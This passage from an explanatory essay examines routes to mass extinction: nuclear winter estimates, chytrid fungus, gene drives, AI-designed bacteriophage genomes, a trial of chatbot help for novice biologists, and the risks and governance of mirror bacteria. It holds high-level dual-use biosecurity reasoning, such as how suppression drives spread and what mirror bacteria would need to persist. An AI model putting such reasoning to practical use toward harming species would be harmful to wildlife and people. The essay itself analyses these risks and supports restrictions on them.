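Kaiho gets these numbers by comparing the present with ancient disasters. He uses four measures: temperature change, mercury in sediments as a sign of pollution, loss of forest, and soot in the stratosphere. For each one, he looks at how severe it was in a past crisis and how many species died out, then uses this to estimate the loss at the expected future level. He averages the four results, in some versions giving pollution and deforestation less weight.

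The averaging has a strange effect. Judged by soot alone, a major nuclear war would eliminate 40–50% of species. Suppose the middle of that range, 45%, and suppose that warming, pollution and deforestation each imply 20%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is

(45 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 ≈ 26%.

So the estimate for a war in a world already under pressure is lower than the estimate for the soot alone. In reality, the pressures would more likely add up, because a population already shrunk by deforestation is less able to survive a freeze.

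The curves are also based on very little data. For warming and pollution, Kaiho relies mainly on three ancient mass extinctions and the present. For soot, he uses only one past event, the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, when he estimates 70% of species died out. One event can't establish how extinctions increase with soot, because many curves pass through the same point.

The asteroid also blocked far more sunlight than a nuclear war would, which may matter a great deal. According to Coupe and colleagues, simulations of the impact involve tens of thousands of teragrams of soot, over a hundred times as much as in the largest war scenario. Light levels fell well below 1% of normal, too dark for photosynthesis. After a nuclear war they would fall to 30–40% of normal on average, though parts of the polar regions would get less than 5% in the first summer. Kaiho's comparison is reasonable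 if cold caused most of the extinctions after the impact, because the cooling after a war would also be extreme. But if most species died out because plants and plankton stopped growing in the dark, he probably overestimates the losses from a war.

The figures also leave out insects, which make up most known animal species, because they are averages for marine animals and tetrapods (land vertebrates). Kaiho has to assume that the Earth and its life were roughly comparable in each crisis. But the ancient warming events lasted for thousands of years or longer, while nuclear soot would be largely gone in about ten years.

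A year later, Kaiho published higher figures. With a nuclear war, losses could reach about 40–70% of land vertebrates and 25–50% of marine animals. The earlier work had put the loss of land vertebrates in a major war at 29–36% in the likely case. The top of the new range for land vertebrates would meet Kaiho's definition of a major mass extinction, at least on land. The method's results changed too much in a year to support a precise forecast. The estimates are useful as a warning that losses in the tens of per cent are conceivable, but nothing so far rules out a much lower figure.

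### Why plants might do better

Kaiho's work covers only animals, and there is no comparable estimate for plants. Many plants have an advantage over almost all large animals because their seeds can lie dormant in the soil, sometimes for decades. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried bottles of seeds in Michigan for his successors to dig up at intervals, and some of those seeds germinated in 2021. A species with seeds that last that long could lose every adult plant in a nuclear winter and grow back when the light returned. Other plants can regrow from roots or bulbs.

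This would not save every species. Many tropical rainforest trees have seeds that die if they dry out or don't sprout soon after falling. Seeds in the soil might germinate in a brief mild spell and then freeze. A plant that depends on one kind of insect for pollination could survive the winter but fail to reproduce if the insect had died out.

Seed banks offer plants some protection against extinction. The Svalbard vault in Norway mainly stores crop seeds, while the Millennium Seed Bank in England has seeds from roughly 40,000 wild species, about a tenth of the world's known plant species. Cold storage keeps seeds alive for many years, but a species that died out in the wild would return only if surviving people planted it. The English seed bank would also need electricity to stay cold, whereas the Svalbard vault is in frozen ground and would warm slowly without power.

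The asteroid impact offers some evidence of how plants cope with a much worse disaster. Peter Wilf and Kirk Johnson estimated in 2004 that up to 57% of plant species in North Dakota disappeared. Mónica Carvalho and colleagues reported in 2021 that plant diversity in Colombia fell by 45% and took about six million years to recover. Ferns, which spread by tiny windblown spores, dominated the vegetation in several parts of the world for a time after the impact. The percentages are regional, and some of the plants that vanished from North Dakota may have survived elsewhere.

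In 2023, Jamie Thompson and Santiago Ramírez-Barahona looked for traces of the disaster in two family trees of living flowering plants, one with about 32,000 species and the other with about 73,000. They found fairly constant extinction rates through time and no sign of a mass extinction at the time of the impact. They concluded that the major lineages, such as families and orders, had largely survived.

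The survival of lineages is compatible with heavy losses of species. If each species had a 75% chance of dying out, independently of the others, a family with ten species would disappear completely with a probability of

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%.

If species died out independently, the chance of a family with 100 species losing all of them would be practically zero. Related species tend to share weaknesses, so the real risk would be higher, but most large families would still keep at least one species. Family trees built from living species are a weak record of ancient extinctions because they leave out groups that died out completely. The 2023 result is still good evidence that a nuclear winter, with far less soot than the asteroid impact, would not wipe out flowering plants. It is much weaker evidence that individual species would survive, especially tropical trees that grow in one small area and whose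 seeds can't last in the soil.

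## Diseases and gene drives that could wipe out wild species

War would kill wild species mostly as a side effect, but a disease attacks them directly and spreads by itself. The most destructive wildlife disease on record is chytridiomycosis, a fungal disease of frogs, toads and salamanders. Biologists have also built gene drives, which might be used to eliminate a species on purpose. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a population even if it harms that population.

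### The fungus that kills frogs

The chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, infects and thickens an amphibian's skin. Amphibians take in water and salts through their skin, so a heavy infection upsets the balance between the two and eventually stops the heart, according to *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*. The fungus came from the Korean peninsula, and trade in amphibians spread it around the world over the past century, as McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) explain in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*.

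Disease can destroy a population quickly. On the Caribbean island of Dominica, more than 85% of the mountain chickens, a species of large frog, disappeared in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that the fungal disease chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species in about fifty years. Of these, 90 were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. By comparison, white-nose syndrome, another fungal disease, had affected six species of bats, and West Nile virus had affected 23 species of birds. The 501 species were 6.5% of known amphibian species, and the 90 were about 1.2%. Chytridiomycosis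 is the worst wildlife disease ever recorded, yet it has killed off far less than 10% of species even among amphibians, the only class of animals it attacks.

Other amphibian specialists dispute the count. In a published comment, Lambert and colleagues (2020) used the same data to rate the strength of the evidence for each species. More than half of the species ended up in a different category from the published one, and for many the only evidence left was expert opinion. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) had raised a similar doubt in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, reporting that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct amphibians supposedly at risk from it. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in their *Response to Comment*, called the criticism too narrow and stood by their figure.

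Both sides agree that the fungus has done great harm. Much of the evidence is unavoidably indirect, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and nobody identified the fungus until 1998. The figure of 501 is therefore better read as an informed estimate than as a minimum.

Many infected species have not collapsed. Biologists have found the chytrid fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 species tested, according to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*. Some strains are less deadly than others, and some amphibians tolerate the infection. Scheele and colleagues found no reported declines in Asia, where the fungus came from, although biologists know less about amphibian populations there. The fungus dies when it dries out, so a species with a large range often has some populations in places that don't suit the fungus. The worst losses were among frogs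 with small ranges in wet mountains.

Of 292 surviving species with known trends, only 60 had begun to recover, mostly through small increases in single populations. A species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a 1 in 10 chance of recovery.

### A tree that survives as a shrub

Chestnut blight did even more damage to its main host, the American chestnut, but the species is still alive. The fungus reached the United States from Asia around 1900 and killed an estimated three to four billion of the trees within about fifty years. The American chestnut had been one of the most common trees in Appalachian forests.

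The blight kills the trunk but usually not the roots, because other microbes in the soil hold the fungus back. Old root systems still send up millions of shoots, but the blight typically kills them before they are large enough to produce nuts. The American chestnut therefore survives mostly as a shrub that seldom reproduces. A few moths that fed only on chestnut may have died out along with the big trees, so a disease could cause extinctions among species it never infects.

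### Why a disease usually runs out of hosts

A simple model helps explain why so few diseases finish off a species. Let R be the number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose a disease reaches a valley with 10,000 frogs, every infected frog dies, and R starts at 4 and falls as the frogs become rarer:

R = 4 × (frogs left ÷ 10,000)

When 2,500 frogs are left, R is 1 and the epidemic stops growing. Deaths continue for a while, because the frogs that are already sick still infect others. In the standard version of this model, about 2% of the frogs, or 200, never catch the disease. R is then 0.08, so a new case would usually not infect any other frogs.

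Two hundred frogs might rebuild the population. But if the valley had started with only 100 frogs, two would be left, and they might both be male. This is one reason many extinctions from disease have happened on islands, where populations are often small.

Chance also affects whether an outbreak takes hold. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* gives the probability that a single case starts an epidemic as 1 − 1/R when R is above 1. With an R of 4, that is 75%, so a quarter of introductions would fail to start one. Ten separate introductions would all fail only about once in a million times, which is why repeated shipments of live animals are so dangerous.

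The model assumes that the frogs catch the disease only from each other. Chytrid also lives in tadpoles and in species that tolerate it, and these keep infecting the vulnerable species however rare it becomes. Suppose each of the 200 survivors had a 50% chance per year of catching a fatal infection from a tolerant neighbour. Without any births, the expected number left after ten years would be

200 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.2 frogs.

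Some pathogens can also survive outside a host. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome persists in the caves where bats hibernate, so a small colony is not much safer than a large one.

The threshold can also disappear because animals look for mates even when few are left. Tasmanian devils get a contagious cancer that spreads through bites, often around mating. If transmission depends on the share of devils that are infected rather than on how many live in an area, the disease could keep spreading until none were left. However, *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on the devils, reported no known case of a disease driving its only host species extinct. According to McCallum and colleagues, genes linked to resistance have since evolved rapidly in devil populations.

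Refuges have saved other species. At least 12 species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around the turn of the twentieth century, when avian malaria first appeared on the islands. Several of the surviving species now live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. Weather can also make a disease more dangerous. A bacterium that saiga antelopes in central Asia normally carry without symptoms has killed up to 60% of the species in hot, humid conditions.

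A disease can directly kill only the species it can infect. The mite that causes sarcoptic mange infects unusually many mammal species and has nearly wiped out one dense population of wombats in Tasmania, but it doesn't infect fish or trees. A mass extinction would require either many separate diseases or one that kills species in very distantly related groups. Mirror bacteria are a hypothetical candidate for such a disease.

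One review that McCallum and colleagues cite attributed only 31 of 833 extinctions, or about 4%, to infectious disease. They think such figures are too low, because the evidence usually disappears with the species. For example, two species of rat on Christmas Island died out within a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. Biologists can link the loss to a parasite only because museums happened to have specimens from before and after that date. Even if the true share were five times as high, disease would explain fewer than a fifth of the 833 extinctions.

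### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive avoids some of these limits because it spreads through mating rather than through sick animals. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene variant passes it to about 50% of its offspring, but if the variant is a gene drive, that share could be, for example, 95%.

Let q be the share of all copies of the gene in a population that carry the drive. If the animals mate at random and the drive does no harm, the share in the next generation is

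q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.95.

Animals with two copies of the drive always pass one on, and those with one copy do so 95% of the time. With ordinary inheritance, the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0.5 and the result is still q, so the share doesn't change. From a starting share of 1%, the two kinds of inheritance lead to very different results.

| Generation | Ordinary inheritance (50%) | Gene drive (95%) |
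|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

A suppression drive is harmful, typically because it makes females infertile if they inherit two copies. Males and most females with one copy can still breed. While the drive is rare, almost no females have two copies, so it spreads nearly as fast as in the table. Once it is common, most females are infertile and the population collapses.

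Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, tested such a drive in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria in Africa. They put 600 mosquitoes in each of two cages, a quarter of them males with one copy of the drive. Males passed it to about 96% of their offspring and females to about 99%. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by the seventh generation, and the eighth produced no eggs. The population in the other cage lasted until the twelfth.

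A later trial used large indoor cages, with mosquitoes of mixed ages and more natural feeding and mating. The drive eliminated the population within a year, according to *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*.

### How a population can resist a drive

The drive cuts the DNA at one place and copies itself in. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut with a small error, and the drive can no longer cut there. If the gene still works, females that inherit this resistant version can breed while others can't, so natural selection favours it. This happened to an earlier drive in the same mosquito. Resistant versions appeared by the second generation and stopped the drive completely.

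The 2018 drive targets a part of a gene that barely varies between mosquitoes, probably because most changes there would make females infertile. Kyrou and colleagues found a few repair errors in their caged mosquitoes, but none seemed to leave the gene working. They don't claim the target is "resistance-proof".

That caution is justified, because a cage holds far fewer mosquitoes than a wild population. If resistance arose in one mosquito in 10 million (an invented rate), a cage that raises 650 mosquitoes per generation for twelve generations would have about a 0.08% chance of producing a resistant one. A wild population of a billion would produce about 100 in every generation. Two successful cage trials are therefore weak evidence that the drive could eliminate the species in the wild. Wild mosquitoes also face predators and competition for food, which might put carriers at a disadvantage.

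People could also try to stop a drive. Researchers have bred mosquitoes with an anti-drive element that held back the drive in cages (*Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions*). Nobody knows how well this would work across a continent.

A drive passes only from parent to offspring, so it stays within a group of animals that interbreed. That group can include more than one species. *Anopheles gambiae* belongs to a group of closely related mosquitoes, some of which occasionally produce hybrids, and the drive's target is nearly identical in the six species that Kyrou and colleagues compared. But a drive in mosquitoes couldn't spread to frogs or bees. A drive's speed also depends on how quickly its host reproduces. Ten generations take about a year for mosquitoes in the tropics but around 250 years for elephants, which leaves plenty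 of time to notice. Wiping out 75% of the species assessed for the Red List would take more than 100,000 separate drives, and drives couldn't spread through organisms that reproduce without mating.

No gene-drive mosquitoes have been in the wild so far, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (November 2026). Target Malaria, the research group behind much of this work, hopes to begin field trials in Africa by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the group's activities there in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks among other reasons. Ali Tapsoba, an opponent there, argues that removing mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment. But a Target Malaria researcher quoted in News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* says other species may fill the same role in the food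 chain.

Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, calls the lack of field trials a moral catastrophe because malaria kills so many children. But he opposes testing a self-spreading drive on an island, since a few escaped insects could spread it across a continent. He prefers drives that become common near the release site and then fade away. Such drives would also pose much less danger to a species as a whole.

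### Virus genomes written by AI

By late 2026 AI could design complete genomes for simple viruses. A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed such genomes with two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which predict genetic sequences much as a language model predicts words. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers built 285 of the designs and that 16 produced working viruses, all of them bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Some killed *E. coli* better than phiX174, the natural virus the designs were based on, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

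Biologists disagree about how new these viruses are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with a background in phages, argues that the researchers in effect taught the model one famous virus and got variations on it. *From prompts to genomes* says the phages show "substantial evolutionary novelty". The resistance result somewhat supports the second view, since a close copy of phiX174 would probably have failed against bacteria that resist the original. But designing a virus from a well-studied one is still much easier than designing one from nothing.

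Success with phages is very weak evidence that AI could design diseases of wild animals and plants. PhiX174 has about 5,400 letters of genetic code, while the chytrid fungus has roughly 24 million and is a living cell with its own life cycle. The team also left viruses of complex organisms out of the relevant training data, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature*. The researchers could test hundreds of designs on bacteria in dishes, but nobody can run that kind of test on a continent's amphibians, so a model would have almost no data on which genomes spread and persist in the wild.

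In response to the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Screening would have to improve as designs move further from known organisms, because comparing orders with a list of known threats works less well for sequences with no natural relative.

### AI as a laboratory adviser

Chatbots could matter more by helping people who lack laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic,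 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The groups differed by a single person on the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%. People with access to a model also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

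The trial is the best available evidence on this question, but it is already dated because newer models are considerably more capable. The participants were also students working alone under a deadline. A trained biologist might benefit more from a model, or might need it less.

Developers sound more worried when they rate their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These ratings are compatible with the trial, which took place that same summer, because the companies were saying that they could not rule out a danger, and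 the trial found a small benefit that might be zero.

Neither the ratings nor the trial was about wildlife. The companies are mainly concerned with weapons against people, including human pandemics, and a model with extensive information about human viruses may have much less about the diseases of beetles or orchids. The trial also did not extend beyond the laboratory, and better laboratory advice would not help an organism find enough susceptible hosts in the wild or keep spreading as those hosts became rare.

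A chatbot is even less able to supply a gene drive, because somebody has to breed the altered animals and release enough of them. For now, ordinary trade is a better-documented danger to wild species than AI. Trade unintentionally spread the chytrid fungus, and Scheele and colleagues want governments to reduce the wildlife trade immediately, before it carries another disease to animals that have never been exposed to it.

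## Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one. Some biologists fear that it could infect frogs, beetles and oak trees, because their defences depend on molecules fitting together and mirror molecules might not fit. It could then infect a far wider range of species than any known pathogen can.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

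Many molecules come in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, which have the same parts but do not fit the same glove. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things use almost only one version of each molecule. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), proteins consist almost exclusively of left-handed amino acids, while life's sugars are right-handed.

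Molecules in living things interact largely by fitting together, so a mirror-image version often fails to work, but not always. People can't digest left-handed glucose, the mirror image of ordinary glucose, but they can taste it, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times by the hosts of a conference on the subject. Some small molecules, such as carbon dioxide, have no handedness because they are identical to their mirror images.

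If every handed molecule in a bacterium were reversed, it would work just like the original, provided its food was also reversed or had no handedness. Evolution could not produce such an organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

### The warning of December 2024

Most of the current concern comes from *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* by 38 scientists. It summarises a 299-page technical report that the group published alongside it. The group included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, as well as researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Most of them had doubted at first that the risk was serious.

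"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, concluded that scientists cannot rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". It recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not give a probability, and Michael Kay, one of the 38, said that they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. They used experiments on mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria to infer how an organism that does not exist would behave. To do the harm they fear, a mirror bacterium would have to find food in the wild, escape its natural enemies, multiply inside its hosts and keep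 spreading.

### What a mirror bacterium could eat

*E. coli* and many other bacteria grow well in the laboratory on nutrients that have no handedness. A mirror version would grow equally well on them, because its chemistry would work the same way. Nobody has tested this on a mirror bacterium, but it is among the safest inferences in the argument.

Suitable food also exists outside the laboratory. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists fatty acids and some products of fermentation, which occur in animals, plants and the wider environment. Some microbes need only simple substances such as carbon dioxide. A roundtable of British experts, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), considered photosynthetic mirror life arguably the greatest threat, because it could survive without an external source of food.

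The dispute is about whether a mirror bacterium could get enough of these nutrients outside the laboratory. Natural bacteria can eat them too, as well as the handed sugars and amino acids that a mirror bacterium would struggle to use. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a sceptical study that treats the shortage of usable food as a severe limit on survival in the wild. Growth in a laboratory flask, where food is plentiful and there are no competitors, shows that a diet is sufficient but not that a bacterium could get enough of it in a pond.

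Adamala and colleagues think that many natural environments, including the inside of a host, contain enough usable nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow. The British experts were less sure about hosts, but they noted that even a little growth inside a host could be harmful and that mirror bacteria might evolve to use natural nutrients.

### Viruses and predators

A mirror bacterium's poor diet would matter less if few things killed it. Bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have to attach to a bacterium's surface and then use its machinery to copy themselves. A mirror bacterium's machinery could not read a natural virus's genes. This too is an inference, but it is hard to see how a natural phage could copy itself inside a mirror bacterium.

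The argument about predators is weaker, and Adamala and colleagues say only that mirror bacteria "may be" resistant to many of them. An amoeba that swallowed a mirror bacterium might be unable to digest it, but the bacterium might still die inside the amoeba.

A simple model shows how food and enemies trade off. Suppose natural and mirror bacteria compete for the same food. Each population grows at a rate of *a* × *F* − *d*, where *F* is the amount of food, *a* is how well the bacteria turn it into growth and *d* is their death rate. Natural bacteria will eat until *F* has fallen to *d* ÷ *a*, when growth and deaths balance. A few mirror bacteria that arrive at that point can multiply only if

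*a* ÷ *d* for mirror bacteria > *a* ÷ *d* for natural bacteria.

Suppose natural bacteria have a death rate of 0.8 per day, made up of 0.2 from viruses, 0.4 from predators and 0.2 from everything else. A mirror bacterium that escaped both viruses and predators would have a death rate of 0.2, so it could spread even if it used food only a little more than a quarter as well as natural bacteria do. If predators still ate it, its death rate would be 0.6, and it would have to use food more than three-quarters as well. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that whether a mirror bacterium spreads or dies out could depend on whether predators eat it, which has not been tested.

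*Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that mirror bacteria might evolve poisons that kill natural life without harming themselves. Natural fungi and bacteria could likewise evolve poisons that kill only mirror microbes, and would start with far greater numbers and variety.

### Getting past immune systems

Many disease-causing bacteria depend on molecules that fit those of a particular host. A mirror bacterium would lack such molecules, but Adamala and colleagues argue that it might not need them. Bacteria regularly enter animals through small wounds and the slightly leaky lining of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it didn't, even a bacterium with no special adaptations might multiply. People born without a working immune system can die from microbes that barely affect anyone else, which supports this part of the argument.

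The evidence that immune systems would fail comes partly from experiments with mirror proteins. Immune cells normally cut a foreign protein into pieces and display them, which helps start antibody production. Mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

However, a whole bacterium carries many other molecules, and some defences depend less on handedness. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) gives as examples part of the complement system (blood proteins that attack microbes) and some antimicrobial peptides. It also says the body might still detect a mirror bacterium's fatty molecules, but is uncertain whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could swallow and kill a mirror one.

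Animals can make antibodies against mirror molecules if the molecules are prepared as a vaccine. Kleinman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, attached three mirror peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a carrier protein and injected them into mice with a substance that boosts the immune response. The mice produced strong antibody responses. A vaccine against mirror bacteria might therefore work, but bacteria in the wild would lack the carrier protein, so infection alone might not trigger the same response.

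The same researchers tested antibiotics without a mirror bacterium by trying the mirror images of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria. The mirror drugs had little or no effect, so by symmetry the ordinary drugs should have little or no effect on mirror bacteria. WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work, those whose molecules have no handedness or that come as a mixture of both mirror-image forms. These drugs might save a patient or a captive breeding colony, but nobody could treat a whole forest with them.

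The strongest counter-argument is that the mismatch could also protect the host. A mirror bacterium might be unable to invade cells, and its toxins might not fit their targets. The British experts wrote that "the balance between immune evasion and reduced pathogenicity is not known". Two of the 38 authors, Greg Winter and Yizhi Cai, took part in that roundtable, so this objection does not come only from outsiders. A mirror bacterium could still do harm just by growing, because it would take up oxygen, nutrients and space as a tumour does. How fast it could grow inside a host again depends on its food supply.

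### From infections to extinctions

Even a bacterium that killed animals of many species might not wipe those species out. The chytrid fungus, for example, infects many more amphibian species than it has wiped out. The technical report describes a more limited danger than mass extinction. It says mirror bacteria "may directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction", as Hanks quotes it in The Debrief, and adds that losing keystone species, on which many others depend, could cause severe disruption.

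David Relman, another author, said in a lecture that mirror bacteria could lead to widespread extinctions if they spread throughout the environment, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

The extinction risk is worth taking seriously mainly because mirror bacteria might live in soil and water without a host, and so could keep infecting the last survivors of a species. Unlike the soot from the asteroid impact, they would not clear after some years, and they would evolve as they spread.

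Some species might escape because they live in places too dry, cold or poor in nutrients for the bacterium. Others might adapt, as Tasmanian devils seem to be doing with their contagious cancer. Insects breed much faster than devils, so many would have more generations to evolve resistance before they died out.

The evidence is also thinnest for invertebrates and plants, which make up most species. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that the immune systems of these organisms are less well studied, although they appear to have similar weaknesses. A forecast of how many species would die therefore depends heavily on defences that biologists understand poorly. The argument for a grave danger to people and other vertebrates is stronger than the argument that most species would disappear.

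Safe experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty. Adamala and colleagues support research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. For example, researchers could coat lifeless particles with mirror molecules and see whether amoebae and insect immune cells swallow them.

### How soon somebody could make one

Chemists already make mirror molecules, and some are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Making a living mirror cell would be much harder. The Government Office for Science notes that scientists don't know how to build, from biological molecules, a working cell that can copy itself, even one with ordinary handedness.

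They are making progress, however. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living components. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell has ordinary handedness and is not alive in the usual sense, but George Church, one of the 38 authors, pointed to it as a significant advance, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026).

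The 38 scientists estimated that creating mirror life was "likely at least a decade away". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave a similar figure but thought that focus and resources might shorten the time. Researchers cited in The Scientist estimated that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The British roundtable reported some consensus on "at least decades", though its members could not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

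These estimates are not fully independent. Two of the Science article's 38 authors gave the same range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and WHO's account draws heavily on the Science article. WHO still wrote "at least a decade" in February 2026, more than a year after the original estimate. Taken literally, that moves the earliest date from about 2035 to 2036, but WHO probably repeated the phrase without meaning to revise the date.

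### Whether AI would bring it closer

Several people expect AI to shorten the wait for mirror bacteria. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful model could shorten it considerably, but he meant a model more capable than any that existed. Internazionale reports that AI is already speeding up synthetic biology, so mirror life might come sooner than scientists expected in 2024. Neither article cites a measurement of how much time AI has saved or would save.

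The experiments on AI and biology in the previous section don't provide a way to make mirror bacteria. The AI-designed phages had ordinary handedness and tiny genomes, and they used the machinery of living bacteria to reproduce. The trial with novices tested basic laboratory skills, but creating mirror life would need leading specialists and a lot of money.

AI would most plausibly help those specialists by interpreting failed experiments and suggesting which to try next. How much time this would save depends on how much of the work has to happen in a laboratory. Suppose the project would take ten years without AI, and AI makes all the thinking and design work ten times as fast but leaves the laboratory work unchanged. If laboratory work takes up seven of the ten years, the total falls to

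7 + 3 ÷ 10 = 7.3 years.

If it takes up only three, the total falls to 3.7 years. AI could save more than this if better predictions made many of the experiments unnecessary. It could save much less if progress depends on undiscovered facts about cells, which a model cannot learn from existing data.

AI could also matter after someone creates the first mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), a project page from the American research organisation RAND, warns that the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify such an organism could spread quickly. A capable model might make that knowledge easier to apply, though nobody has tested this either.

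### Restrictions and proposals

By late 2026 many institutions had taken a position on mirror life, but few of their measures were binding.

| Body and date | Measure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | Recommends a global forum to agree on limits | No |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Calls for a precautionary global moratorium | No |
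| US government, July 2026 | Bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Yes, for federally funded research |
| RAND, July 2026 | Proposes a strategy of prevention for the United States | No |
| Singapore conference, September 2026 | Met to develop recommendations on governance | No |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the administration released on 28 July, bans dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

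The ban has two large gaps. It does not outlaw privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legal measures. Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous research funded by others, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The policy also generally permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy would therefore allow a company to use AI to study how to build a mirror organism, although a White House office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

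Unlike the American policy, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* is addressed to the whole world. It calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" but those of mirror molecules low. It recommends that governments agree on clear limits before anyone is able to cross them.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the motives of those who might try to create it. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. That would be hard for a government that fears falling behind, but a mirror bacterium would be a poor weapon because it could infect the attacker's own people and crops. The strategy starts from the experts' warning, so it is not further evidence for it.

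The hosts of the Singapore conference, held on 28 and 29 September, want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and suggest increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. That may be more workable than a single limit, because scientists disagree about where to draw one. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, includes an argument for stopping legitimate research well short of a mirror organism, so that nobody with worse intentions can complete the last steps. The British experts objected that stopping all research would deprive the country of useful medicines and materials and make the risks harder to manage.

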